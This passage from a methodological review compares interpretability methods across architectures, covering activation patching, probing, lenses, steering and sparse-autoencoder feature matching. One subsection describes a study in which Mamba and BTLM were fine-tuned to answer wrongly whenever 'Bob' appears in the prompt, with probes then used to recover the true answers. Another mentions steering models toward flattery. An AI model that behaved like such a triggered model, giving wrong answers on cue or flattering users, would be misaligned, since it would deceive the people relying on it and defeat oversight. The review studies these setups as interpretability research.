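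Gemma 4 is the main exception. It has no image encoder, and a single linear step passes the image into the language model. Its repair limit was 26.39 on MMBench and 22.37 on GQA, whereas no other model's limits differed by more than 1.46 layers, so a repair limit for Gemma must be given for a specific task. Its early layers may do the work of an encoder, as Bhutani and colleagues suggest, but one model of this kind is too few to tell. Without Gemma, the two prediction errors fall to 1.19 and 2.30 layers. Skipping layers also made Gemma's first MMBench estimate less accurate. Interpolating between layers 24 and 36 gave 28.59, and testing the layers in between lowered it by 2.2.

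### Failed patches and duplicate experiments

A patch that never reaches the model gives an effect of zero, which looks like a finding. Bhutani and colleagues therefore required every patch to pass four checks:

- The saved activation and the one it replaces have the same shape.
- The code that overwrites the activation actually runs during the forward pass.
- Setting the activation to zero changes at least one answer.
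- Restoring everything at the first possible point reproduces the clean answer.

The last two would catch a patch that runs without error but changes a part of the network the model doesn't use. They take little effort and matter most on a new architecture, where the names and positions of components are unfamiliar.

Another trap is to count one experiment twice. Researchers often patch in both directions: they restore clean activations in a corrupted run to see what is sufficient for the answer, and put corrupted activations into a clean run to see what is necessary. Call the tokens before the picture P, the image tokens I and the text after it T. Putting degraded image tokens into the clean run leaves the model with

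P, degraded I, clean T.

Restoring the clean text tokens in the degraded run leaves it with

P, degraded I, clean T.

P comes before the picture, so it is the same in both runs. Everything from that layer on is therefore identical, including the results. Someone who ran both and saw the same curve might have reported that two methods agree, even though the setup guaranteed that the curves would match.

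Restoring the clean image tokens and restoring the clean text tokens are different experiments. For a few layers, either one was enough to bring back the answer. This overlap lasted 1.3 layers in LLaVA and 4.4 in Gemma.

### Readable and usable information

In five of the models, Bhutani and colleagues also trained linear probes to read the answer from the image tokens. In the deepest layer they tested, the probes' accuracy on degraded photos was still 79 to 89% of their accuracy on clean ones. Restoring the clean image tokens at that depth repaired 0 to 1.2% of the answers. These percentages have different denominators, so they can't be meaningfully subtracted, but the contrast is too large for the denominators to explain.

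This is probably because the text tokens already contain the relevant information from the image, so changing the image tokens afterwards has little effect.

The depth at which probing and patching start to give different results varies between models. At 45% depth, LLaVA is past its repair limit, but Qwen2-VL has not reached its own. Probes at that depth might be equally accurate in both models, even though only Qwen2-VL would still depend on the content of its image tokens.

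### Patching recurrent layers

Overwriting image tokens worked in Qwen3.5 as it did in the other models. But three out of four layers in Qwen3.5 are recurrent and have no attention to block, so Bhutani and colleagues had to exclude it from a check that blocks attention from the question to the picture. The check can't be applied to Mamba either, because none of its layers have attention.

Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. In both models, they swapped the subject of a sentence (Michael Jordan for Pelé, in a prompt about the sport he played), overwrote windows of ten layers and normalised the change in probability. Instead of attention and MLP outputs, they had to patch three quantities inside each Mamba layer: the output of the part that carries information between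 tokens, the output of a gate that regulates it, and the output of the whole layer.

Mamba and Pythia both showed strong effects at the last token of the subject in early and middle layers (the early site), and at the last token of the prompt in late layers (the late site). The part of Mamba that carries information between tokens had strong effects only at the late site, much like attention. Pythia's MLPs had strong effects only at the early site, but no part of Mamba showed this pattern, so researchers can compare only whole layers of the two models there.

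Blocking the path from one token to another was harder because each Mamba layer has a short convolution, before the recurrent step, that mixes every token with the three before it. Removing a token's contribution to the state therefore leaves traces of it in the next three tokens. When Sen Sharma and colleagues tried this, the model could often still use information from the removed token. They instead blocked all information flowing from a token to any later token, which is a less precise experiment.

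Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, cut single paths between tokens by setting one entry of the recurrent step's token-to-token matrix to zero. On 672 facts that all their main models got right, cutting the path from the subject to the last token in later-middle layers lowered the probability of the right answer in both Mamba and GPT-2. Other paths differed between the models, with GPT-2 depending on the words for the relation (such as "is owned by") in very early layers and Mamba in late ones.

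The shared result is more convincing, since it appeared despite any leak through the convolution. A missing effect in Mamba is harder to interpret, because information may have passed through the convolution instead. When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's path to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the right answer's probability rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They call this surprising and leave it unexplained. The result looks suspicious, because an intervention that has this effect on every answer may have pushed the model into a state that never occurs in normal use.

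The nine-layer window covered 37.5% of the layers in the smallest models, and the intervention degraded these models much more than larger ones. With smaller windows, the small models behaved more like the large ones, so intervening on a fixed number of layers is not equally strong across model sizes.

#### Which token to patch

The convolution can also move information to a different token. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, gave a 48-layer Mamba model sentences that named three friends and then repeated two of the names, and the model had to supply the third. Layer 39 was a bottleneck, and its convolution shifted each name one position forward before the name entered the recurrent state. *Towards Universality* (2024) found a similar shift in another Mamba model that had to continue a repeated sequence. In layer 17, patching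 mattered one position after the token the model had to recall. A researcher who patched the recurrent step at the name's own position, as one would in a transformer, could miss the effect.

The choice of which unit to patch can even reverse a conclusion about the mechanism. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models of seven architectures on lists such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", where the right continuation is 3. They corrupted the key (the first C) and restored activations between the first and second layers. In the transformer, restoring the activation at the value's position (3) brought the right answer's probability back to 100%. The model had stored the key together with its value, which is the first step of induction. In the largest Mamba model, restoring the activation at the value's position gave only 5%,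 while restoring it at the final C gave 90%, the model's normal performance, so Mamba seemed to skip the step of storing the key with its value.

Then they patched inside the layer, just after the short convolution, and found that Mamba did link key and value there, usually one token later than the transformer, at the next key. Mamba was using a form of induction after all, but it carried out both steps within one layer, so patching between layers could not separate them. Someone comparing only whole layers would have mistaken what is mostly a difference in where the steps happen for a difference in mechanism.

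#### Removing and replacing

In hybrid models, the result also depends on whether the intervention replaces a component's output or removes it. *Who Asks, Who Answers* gives Qwen3.5-9B a small dictionary with entries such as "mango=wood" and asks for one of the values. A block of three recurrent layers prepares the query that the next attention layer uses to find the entry. When the researchers replaced this block's output at the last token with its output from a question about another key, the model answered the other question 99% of the time. When they removed the block's contribution, accuracy stayed at 100%.

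Later attention layers had compensated for the loss, but the logit difference still fell from 23.8 to 11.6, and the attention layer's focus on the right entry dropped from 0.83 to 0.06. In Granite 4.0-1B, a smaller hybrid without this backup, removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to zero. The block therefore seems irrelevant in one model and indispensable in the other if judged by accuracy after removal, although it has the same function in both. That accuracy depends on both the block's contribution and the amount of redundancy elsewhere in the model. Testing single layers would also have been misleading, since removing or replacing one had little effect except in the first layer.

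### A checklist for moving a patching experiment

1. **Contrast.** Write down what differs between the clean and corrupted inputs, and keep that difference the same in both groups. If the text experiment swaps one landmark's name for another, the image experiment should swap one landmark's photo for another.
2. **Corruption.** Prefer natural swaps to noise. Use at least two corruptions, match the damage they do in each model, and check whether the models keep their order.
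3. **Unit.** Patch the whole region that holds the object before trying single tokens, and give both the number of tokens and their share of the input. In Mamba, patch before and after the short convolution, and include the next three positions.
4. **Window.** Start with single layers. If their effects are too small, use windows that cover the same share of each network, and report the single-layer results alongside. Test every layer near a turning point.
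5. **Output.** Use a logit difference where there are two rival answers. For a time-series forecast or a motor command, measure movement along the line from the corrupted to the clean output. Add accuracy as a second measure, because it can hide a large loss.
6. **Normalisation.** Report the clean, corrupted and patched scores as well as the ratio. Fix a minimum gap between clean and corrupted scores in advance, and exclude inputs that fall below it.
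7. **Working patch.** Confirm that zeroing the activation changes some answers and that a full restoration at the earliest point reproduces the clean output.
8. **Direction.** Both restore and remove the component. If only one has an effect, look for a backup elsewhere in the network before comparing models.
9. **Independence.** Before counting two interventions as separate evidence, write out which activations each one leaves in the model. If the lists are identical, there is only one experiment.

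## Moving probes between architectures and kinds of data

Zeroing an activation can show whether a patch reaches the model, but probing has no such check. A probe returns an accuracy for any set of vectors and labels, even if the vectors were taken from the wrong place in the model.

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) describes how easily standard software can lead researchers to compare activations from different points in two models. A Mamba block returns its output separately from the residual stream, which does not yet include that output. Saving only the stream therefore gives activations from one block too early, with a relative error of 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. In Pythia, the standard option for saving every layer returns the last one after a final normalisation step. A comparison of the two models' last layers could therefore pair a Mamba vector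 from the wrong block with a rescaled Pythia vector, and the accuracies would not reveal the mismatch. Jiang adds Mamba's two vectors and reads both models straight after each block, before any final normalisation.

### What accuracy depends on besides the model

Suppose a linear probe predicts a landmark's country correctly for 90% of written names and 75% of photographs. The model may represent the country less clearly for photographs, but the gap could have other causes. If 80% of the written names are of landmarks in France, always answering "France" scores 80% on them. The country may be predictable from a name's spelling alone, but rarely from raw pixels. The activation at a name's last token can contain information from the whole name, whereas an early image patch may cover only sky. The probe may also have learned part of the task itself, which longer activations make easier because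 a linear probe has one weight per class for every number in the activation.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much the probe itself contributes to its accuracy. In its control task for grammatical tagging, every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can get these labels right only by memorising each word's label. The proposed measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

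A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model with recurrent layers, scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the larger one could have reached its score with much less help from ELMo's representation of grammar. Ranking ELMo's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy reversed their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), possibly because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word. The ranking of two architectures could also depend on which measure is used.

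Control accuracy, and therefore selectivity, depends on the model as well as the probe, because a probe can memorise a label for each word only if the activation shows which word it is. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the study, although the study's other experiments suggested the opposite. Reporting both accuracies is safer than reporting only their difference. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead scores a probe by how compactly it lets one encode the labels, which accounts for effort as well as final accuracy.

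Control tasks also don't move easily to other kinds of data. Words recur, but an audio frame or a stretch of temperature readings almost never repeats exactly, so there is no vocabulary to which one could attach random labels. Researchers have to ask what a probe could exploit in their own data:

- *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives each position in a chain of reasoning a random label, because position alone predicts part of the outcome there. A separate control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.
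- *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which probes robot models for how much of a task remains, trains probes of increasing size on real and shuffled labels and looks for a widening gap.
- *Excess Separability* (2026) adds the best classifier one can build from surface differences between the inputs.

These baselines are all sensible, but they subtract different things, so a selectivity of 0.2 against shuffled labels is not the same result as a selectivity of 0.2 against a surface classifier.

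### Fifteen tasks on time-series transformers

*Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (Kim and Kim, 2026) is the most thorough recent attempt to compare probes across designs. It studies models that forecast quantities such as electricity use, weather and exchange rates. It tests whether attention or the feed-forward network (earlier called the MLP) makes properties of a series readable, and whether the answer changes with token size. Kim and Kim probed five models on eight datasets with 15 tasks, reading the activation at the embedding, after attention and after the feed-forward network. A component's gain is the rise in probe accuracy from just before it to just after it.

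PatchTST, the main model, cuts a series into patches of 16 consecutive points and turns each patch into a token with a linear map. A linear probe on the embedding could tell whether a patch rises or falls with 94.9 to 99.9% accuracy, depending on the dataset. It reached only 27.7 to 54.9% for three other properties: the patch's variance, its roughness (the average squared difference between neighbouring points) and how evenly its power spreads over frequencies. Each label was one of four equal-sized classes, so guessing scores 25%.

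The split between variance and direction follows from arithmetic. Among patches of two points, (0, 1) and (1, 0) vary, and the flat patch (0.5, 0.5) lies halfway between them. Any linear score of the flat patch is the average of the other two scores, so no linear score can rank both varying patches above the flat one. A linear probe can therefore recover variance well only after some non-linear step in the network. It can recover direction without such a step, because the last point minus the first is already a linear function of the patch.

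The average gains on the three harder properties in the first layer were as follows, in percentage points.

| Model | What one token holds | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 16 points | +6.4 | +20.4 |
| PatchTST trained without attention | 16 points | 0 | +28.8 |
| PatchTST with one-point tokens | 1 point | +10.9 | +2.3 |
| iTransformer | a whole series of 96 points | +13.8 | +5.5 |

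In PatchTST, the feed-forward gain is 3.2 times the attention gain on average, though only 1.3 times on the weather data. In iTransformer, where attention combines different series instead of different times, the attention gain is 2.5 times the feed-forward gain. A fifth model, CATS, has no comparable attention gain, because its tokens start as blank queries and get all their information from the input through attention.

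The feed-forward gain nearly disappears when each token covers a single point. This makes sense because the feed-forward network processes each token separately and a single point has no variance. Kim and Kim averaged the activations of 16 consecutive tokens before probing so that they could keep the 16-point labels. Joining the activations end to end instead gave the same pattern on the four datasets they checked.

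With two points per token, the feed-forward gain returned to between 13.0 and 31.4 points on those datasets. This result is harder to interpret because the labels also changed, describing two points instead of sixteen. With two points, variance and roughness both depend only on the distance between them, so two of the three tasks have identical labels. The increase therefore can't be attributed to the shorter tokens alone.

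#### Accuracies that say little

One of the 15 tasks was to identify the strongest of four frequency bands in a patch. The probe scored 98.5% on the exchange-rate data, where 98.55% of the patches belong to the same band. On every dataset, the probe only matched the score from always guessing the most common band, so Kim and Kim set the task aside.

They also left out a ninth dataset, on solar power. Nothing varies in 55.4% of its patches because it is night, so the four variance classes collapse, and a probe at the embedding scores 86.1% by separating night from day. Probes at the embedding scored at most 53.7% on the other datasets. Jiang had a similar problem when probing models for a running count of brackets in code, where ordinary accuracy and accuracy averaged over the classes differed by up to 0.55.

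Kim and Kim also report selectivity, but their control gives every token an independent random label, which no probe can predict better than chance on new data. Control accuracy therefore stays at about 25% for any probe, and subtracting it only removes the chance level. They acknowledge this and use a linear probe to limit capacity.

The result depends on using a linear probe. On four datasets, a probe with one hidden layer scored 91 to 99% on the three harder properties at the embedding, and the feed-forward network changed this by at most 1.4 points. For variance on one electricity dataset, the linear probe scored 38.9% at the embedding and the non-linear one 99.0%. The embedding already contained the information, and the network only made it easier for a linear probe to read. A linear probe is the right choice for PatchTST because the model's forecast also comes from a linear step, so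 the probe can read what that step can use. The choice of probe would need a different justification for a model whose final stage is non-linear.

#### Which comparisons need which invariance

Kim and Kim compare absolute accuracies only within the PatchTST family, whose tasks all describe 16-point patches. For iTransformer they compare the ratio of the two gains. The factor model from psychology explains why this is a good rule. Let η be how easily a linear step can really read the property, and suppose that in model g

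accuracy = τ_g + λ_g η.

A gain is the difference between two accuracies, so τ_g cancels and the gain equals λ_g(η_after − η_before). Dividing one gain by another from the same model also cancels λ_g.

| Comparison between models | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Absolute accuracy | Equal slopes and zero points (scalar invariance) |
| Gain in percentage points | Equal slopes (metric invariance) |
| Ratio of two gains | The same structure (configural invariance), and a straight-line relation within each model |

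The ratio requires the weakest assumption, but nobody has tested that assumption here. Accuracy can't be a linear measure all the way to 100%. In the electricity dataset just mentioned, accuracy on variance rises from 38.9% to 49.2% after attention and to 83.7% after the feed-forward network, so the second gain is 3.3 times the first. On a log-odds scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%, the ratio is 4.0. The feed-forward network's gain is larger on both scales, but the size of the ratio depends on the scale. The ratio also becomes useless when attention's gain is near zero, as it was on four of the eight datasets in PatchTST.

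The two models also differ slightly in structure. iTransformer has a non-linear normalisation step that the researchers had to count as part of attention, while the corresponding step in PatchTST is linear and makes no difference to a linear probe. iTransformer also removes each series' mean and spread before forming its token, although the labels depend on them. Attention can recover some of this information from related series, which the feed-forward network can't do. Part of attention's lead in iTransformer may therefore come from how the researchers defined the labels. The finding that different components lead in the two models is plausible, but the ratios of 2.5 one way and 3.2 the other shouldn't be treated as measurements on the same scale.

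#### Does the forecast depend on the same components?

To find out, Kim and Kim switched components off in all layers of the trained models. The average increase in forecasting error was:

| Model | Attention off | Feed-forward off |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 15.7% | 35.1% |
| iTransformer | 18.5% | 14.0% |
| CATS | 132.8% | 6.1% |

The ratio of the damage from switching off attention to the damage from switching off the feed-forward network puts the models in the same order as probing does, but this is weak evidence that the methods agree. CATS was bound to rank as the most dependent on attention because attention is its only access to the input. Only the order of the other two models could vary, and chance would match it half the time. Results also differ between datasets. In iTransformer, switching off the feed-forward network did more damage than switching off attention on four of the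 eight. With one-point tokens the two methods conflict, since probing favours attention but switching off the feed-forward network harmed the forecasts more on all four datasets tested.

Switching attention off in a trained model mostly measures how much that model had come to rely on it. By contrast, a PatchTST trained without attention from the start had only 2.0% more error than the full model, and its feed-forward network made the three properties just as readable. Activation patching couldn't fairly compare the two components because it favours the feed-forward network, whose clean output already includes the effect of clean attention.

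Testing whether a model uses one particular property is harder still. The usual test deletes the direction that the probe found and checks whether performance drops. Jiang shows that this often leaves the property in the activation. For example, if an activation stores a value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y perfectly. In small transformers, Mamba models and older recurrent networks, newly fitted probes almost always recovered the original accuracy after such a deletion.

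Jiang therefore removed one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, compared with under 3% for random deletions of the same size. When Kim and Kim tried a similar procedure on PatchTST, it removed between 33% and 94% of the dimensions in the wider models, and the damage didn't differ consistently from that of a random-label control. Refitting the probe after a deletion is easy and should be routine, especially since a property can remain readable in a layer after the model has stopped using it there.

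### The same words in text and speech

*Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) probed text and speech models for the same labels on the same words. The data are English audiobooks in which a program used each word's pitch, loudness and length to rate it as not emphasised, emphasised or strongly emphasised. The table gives accuracy on the three levels.

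| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The word's most common label | 62.0% |
| Word lengths, pauses and position only | 65.0% |
| Qwen3.8 27B (text), embedding, linear probe | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.8 27B (text), best layer, linear probe | 66.7% |
| Whisper (speech), best layer, linear probe | 78.7% |
| Labelling program run again | 91.4% |

Whisper's 12-point lead doesn't show that it represents emphasis better, because the speech probe measures how one person read the sentence, while the text probe measures how people tend to read it. The program computed the labels from the recordings, so the answer is in Whisper's input and only partly in the text. Two people reading the same passage got the same label for just 63.8% of words. From this figure, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate that a perfect text model could score at most about 79.9% on average, if readers vary independently.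 They also found that Whisper's predictions matched the reader in the recording on 80.3% of words and another reader of the same text on 65.8%, whereas a text model showed no such difference.

One could try to correct for this by calculating how much of the possible improvement over the word baseline each model achieves. Whisper achieves (78.7 − 62.0) / (91.4 − 62.0), or 57%. Qwen's share depends on the ceiling for text, which is unknown. If the ceiling is 79.9%, Qwen achieves 26% and ranks below Whisper. But the ceiling could be as low as 68.8%, the best score any text model reached, in which case Qwen achieves 69% and ranks above Whisper.

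Equal scores can be just as misleading. When classifiers only had to detect whether a word was emphasised at all, one using only word lengths, pauses and position scored 83.2% and the best text model scored 83.3%, though the two relied on almost entirely different information.

The size of the probe matters too. The linear probe gained 3.8 points from Qwen's embedding to its best layer. A recurrent probe, which can itself combine information from neighbouring words, gained only 1.3 points and scored 66.6% even when random vectors replaced the model's activations. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis rightly rely on the linear probe for claims about what the models represent.

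#### Frames, words and encoders

The same study averaged Whisper's audio frames within each word to get one vector per word. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) instead probes single frames and gives each the label of the word being spoken. Averaging may blur changes within a word. Sampling single frames gives long words more weight, because they contain more frames, and emphasised words tend to be long. A study of emphasis could therefore get different accuracies with these two methods, even on the same model.

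Layer numbers can also mislead, because many audio language models process sound in a separate encoder before the language model starts. *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (2026) points out that probing only the language model can't show whether it or the encoder turned sound into phonetic information. In Qwen2-Audio, for example, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that emphasis was most readable at layer 22 of 32 in the encoder. In the language model, it was most readable at layer 3 of 32 and became less so in later layers. Someone who probed only the language model might conclude that it works out emphasis in its first few layers.

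A suitable baseline for probing speech models is a network trained on audio without speech. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) uses such a network to show how much a probe gets from general acoustic processing. According to the paper, its probes have different scales, so only the layers at which they peak can be compared.

### Reading recurrent models through a lens

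The lens that found "Seattle" in Mamba-2's state is one of several. The simplest, the logit lens, predicts the next token from a middle layer's activation h by skipping the remaining layers and applying the model's own final step:

logit lens(h) = Norm(h) W_U,

where Norm is the final normalisation and W_U the matrix that turns a vector into a score for every token. The tuned lens first applies a correction, Ah + b, which researchers train separately for each layer so that the prediction comes close to the model's final one.

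In 2024, *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* tested the logit lens and the tuned lens on Mamba and RWKV. The tuned lens worked much as it does in transformers, with predictions that improved steadily from layer to layer and were more accurate than the logit lens's throughout. But in early layers the logit lens did far worse on Mamba than on RWKV, because Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and vectors back into tokens (tied embeddings), a design choice unrelated to recurrence. Until the layers have changed a token's vector much, it is still most similar to that token's own embedding, so the logit lens returns the current token instead of the next one. The researchers suspect that tying also explains why the tuned lens was less accurate on Mamba at equal relative depth. Comparing Mamba with a transformer that ties its embeddings, such as GPT-2, would test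 this.

Moving a lens to speech changes its meaning more. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) applies a tuned lens to Whisper and to WavLM, a speech model that doesn't predict next words. The researchers had to build next-word labels from timed transcripts. In a text model, the lens approximates the model's final prediction, but in WavLM it is an ordinary probe for upcoming words.

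Using a lens that covers only some layers can also create a false trend. Wang and Reid gave models a list of 80 words and counted how many earlier words their lens for the recurrent state could still recover. With only some layers, the lens recovered 0.3 words in Mamba-1 and 3.1 in Mamba-2, which looked like progress between generations. With all 63 usable layers, it recovered 7.5 in Mamba-1 and 6.7 in Mamba-2.

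The shape of a profile across layers may depend more on the task than on the architecture. Jiang trained small models to track whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. In Mamba the answer became readable only in the last layer, while in the transformer it built up gradually. When the task was to track how deeply brackets are nested, the answer was readable from the first layer in the transformer and built up gradually in Mamba. Testing only one of these tasks would have suggested a fixed difference between the architectures.

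#### Probes for answers a model doesn't give

The 2024 study also fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text collection, to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers trained probes on easy questions without Bob and tested them on hard questions with Bob, where the model's own answer was unreliable. A logistic probe separated true from false statements with a score of 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

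The method works in both Mamba and BTLM, but it is doubtful that it works better in Mamba. In the summary, one type of probe scores 0.76 in Mamba and 0.52 in BTLM, by far the largest gap. But that probe's BTLM scores on the eleven tasks average 0.71, and its score on the last task is 0.52, so the summary figure is probably a copying error. About half of Mamba's remaining lead comes from a single set of science questions.

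#### How large is a steering vector?

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, rather than reading one as a probe does. To steer a model towards a behaviour such as flattery, researchers average its activations over answers that show the behaviour, subtract the average over answers that don't, and add a multiple of the difference as the model runs. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM.

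Steering strength may have differed between the models, so the results don't show that Mamba is harder to steer. For example, a vector of length 10 changes an activation of length 20 much more than it changes one of length 200. The researchers had found that vectors of equal length have unequal effects across models, so they instead multiplied each model's own average difference by a factor, usually between −3 and 3. This is a reasonable unit within one model, but a factor of 2 may not be equally strong in another. They also reported the largest effect over all layers, which favours models with more layers.

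A fairer comparison would plot the effect against the added vector's length divided by the activation's length, and would also show the effect of a random vector of equal length. Wang and Reid included random directions of matched length. Their new steering method made Mamba-2 report a chosen concept in 333 of 335 trials, compared with 114 for an older method. They don't call the new method more efficient, because the two methods also changed the activations by different amounts.

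The effects of steering different parts of a model don't simply add up. When Wang and Reid steered only the recurrent state of Mamba-3, the model gave the intended answer to a two-step question in 16 of 90 trials, but it never did when they also steered the residual stream.

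## Matching sparse autoencoder features between models

A researcher chooses in advance which property a probe detects, so the label "France" is the same in every model. An SAE learns its own features and numbers them arbitrarily, so feature 4,309 in one dictionary doesn't correspond to feature 4,309 in another. Before comparing how two models respond to landmarks, a researcher has to find out which features correspond and which have no counterpart.

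### How to pair two features

The most common method is to run both models on the same inputs, correlate the strength of each feature in model A with that of every feature in model B, and keep the highest correlation for each feature in A. Correlation doesn't depend on scale, so if a feature is always twice as strong in B as in A, the correlation is 1. This is convenient because nobody knows in advance how the two scales relate. But it also means that a perfect correlation doesn't show that equal strengths in A and B are equivalent, so matching can support configural invariance at most.

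Another method compares only the inputs on which two features fire, meaning those where a feature's strength is above zero or some other threshold. The score is the intersection over union (IoU) of the two sets of inputs, which is the Jaccard index again, but counting inputs instead of circuit connections.

Suppose feature A fires on 100 of 1,000 tokens, feature B on 80, and both on 60. At least one fires on 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 tokens, so the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. If B instead fires on 400 tokens, including all 100 of A's, the IoU falls to 100/400 = 0.25.

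The IoU that two unrelated features reach by chance also depends on how often they fire. If each fires independently on a share p of the tokens, their expected IoU is about p / (2 − p), which is 0.005 for features that fire on 1% of tokens and 0.33 for features that fire on half of them. An IoU of 0.3 is therefore strong evidence that two rare features match, but no evidence that two very common ones do.

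A researcher can also compare the features' directions in the two decoders, usually by cosine similarity. This works only if both SAEs describe the same activations, such as two SAEs trained on one layer with different seeds. The cosine between a Pythia-160M feature and a Mamba-130M feature is meaningless, even though both models' activations have 768 dimensions, because each model learned independently what its dimensions represent.

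The remaining option is to train one dictionary on several models at once, so that they all share the same numbered features. The features then don't need to be matched, but joint training builds in some of the correspondence that a researcher might want to test.

Correlation, IoU and joint training all need a common list of inputs. Two text models with the same tokenizer can use any long text, but a text model and an image model have no inputs in common. If researchers paired 1,000 sentences with 1,000 unrelated photos, the correlation would depend on the arbitrary order of the photos. They therefore use pairs that belong together, such as photos and their captions. Each pair is then a single data point, so they have to summarise each feature's activations over all the patches of a photo or all the words of a caption.

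Pairing images with captions introduces its own error, because captions leave things out. If 100 photos show a bicycle and only 60 of their captions mention it, a perfect bicycle feature for images and a perfect one for text would have an IoU of 0.6. Bicycle features from two image models could reach 1 on the same photos. If a text model and an image model match less closely than two image models do, the difference may therefore be due more to the captions than to the models.

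### Mamba and Pythia, matched twice

*Towards Universality* compared Pythia-160M, a transformer with 12 layers, with Mamba-130M, which has 24. Both models use the same tokenizer and were trained on the same dataset. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features after every layer of both models and ran them on a million tokens of web text. For each Pythia feature, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the most correlated feature. These highest correlations averaged 0.74.

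For comparison within the same architecture, the researchers also looked for Pythia's features in a second set of SAEs, trained on the same Pythia model with a different seed, and in a second Pythia model trained from a different seed.

| Where the researchers looked for matches | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, new SAEs | 0.81 |
| Another Pythia model | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

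Most of the gap between 0.74 and a perfect correlation of 1 arises without any difference in architecture. Retraining the SAEs accounts for 0.19, retraining the language model for another 0.05, and switching to Mamba for only 0.02. This breakdown is rough because correlations don't strictly add up. For 90% of Pythia's features, the correlation with the best match in Mamba was between 0.22 lower and 0.14 higher than the correlation with the best match in the other Pythia. For over 60%, the two correlations were nearly equal.

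Other studies should copy this correction, although it slightly favours Mamba. With 24 layers, Mamba has 589,824 candidates for each match, compared with 294,912 for the second Pythia, and a larger pool can only raise the highest correlation. The advantage may be small because neighbouring layers share many features. Searching only every second Mamba layer would remove it.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of feature. Pairs with a correlation near 1 typically respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. Pairs with a broader theme mostly have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, and pairs below 0.2 usually have no discernible pattern. SAEs also find many single-token features in random networks, so a fourth row in the table for a Mamba model with random weights would have shown how much of the 0.74 comes from the shared vocabulary alone.

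The matches also suggest how to pair layers. A feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 most often has its best match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24, which is at the same relative depth. Matches follow relative depth less exactly near the input, where Mamba's first seven layers match Pythia's first three. A repeat with RWKV gave similar results with slightly lower correlations.

#### What 99.98% counts

*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) compares features from one layer near the middle of Mamba-130M with features from a similar layer of Pythia-70M, using 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature, it records the highest IoU with any Pythia feature. The paper reports that 99.98% of Mamba's features align strongly and concludes that the two models share nearly identical representations.

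The figure means that 12,285 of 12,288 features had a best IoU above 0.35. Nagaraj and colleagues chose this cut-off after looking at the scores, which ran from 0.234 to 0.411. The "upper boundary" near which the features cluster is therefore the highest observed score, well below the possible maximum of 1. If two features fire equally often, an IoU of 0.35 means that they share about 52% of their firings, rising to only about 58% at the study's highest IoU. Under the stricter but common requirement of an IoU above 0.5, no features would count as aligned.

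The study also has no null, meaning the scores one would get if no features corresponded. Nagaraj and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest sampling random pairs of features. That baseline would be too low, because each Mamba feature was matched to the best of 32,768 candidates, not a random one. A better null would pair Mamba's activations on one article with Pythia's on another and then repeat the whole search. This would preserve the dictionary sizes and how often each feature fires, and remove only the correspondence between features.

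The null may be high, because the features may fire very often. Two unrelated features that each fire on 52% of tokens have an expected IoU of 0.35. SAE features normally fire much less often than that, but Nagaraj and colleagues count any strength above zero as firing and don't report how often their features fire. Very frequent firing would also explain the narrow range of scores. All but three of their features score between 0.35 and 0.41, regardless of what they respond to, whereas *Towards Universality* found matches from almost none to almost perfect. This is a guess, but checking it would take a few minutes with the saved activations.

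The dictionaries also differ in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. This difference matters most for the three features that did not align. One of them fires on slashes in web addresses, on hyphens and on part of a Spanish title, while its closest Pythia counterpart fires only after times in tables. Nagaraj and colleagues hypothesize that Mamba's fixed-size state forces it to merge unrelated formatting patterns, but the smaller dictionary might merge them in any architecture.

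So the evidence for similar features in Mamba and Pythia comes from the 2024 study, whose result of 0.74 can be compared with two reference values. The 99.98% looks more impressive, but it adds no evidence until someone calculates a null value to compare it with.

### Speech models that don't match

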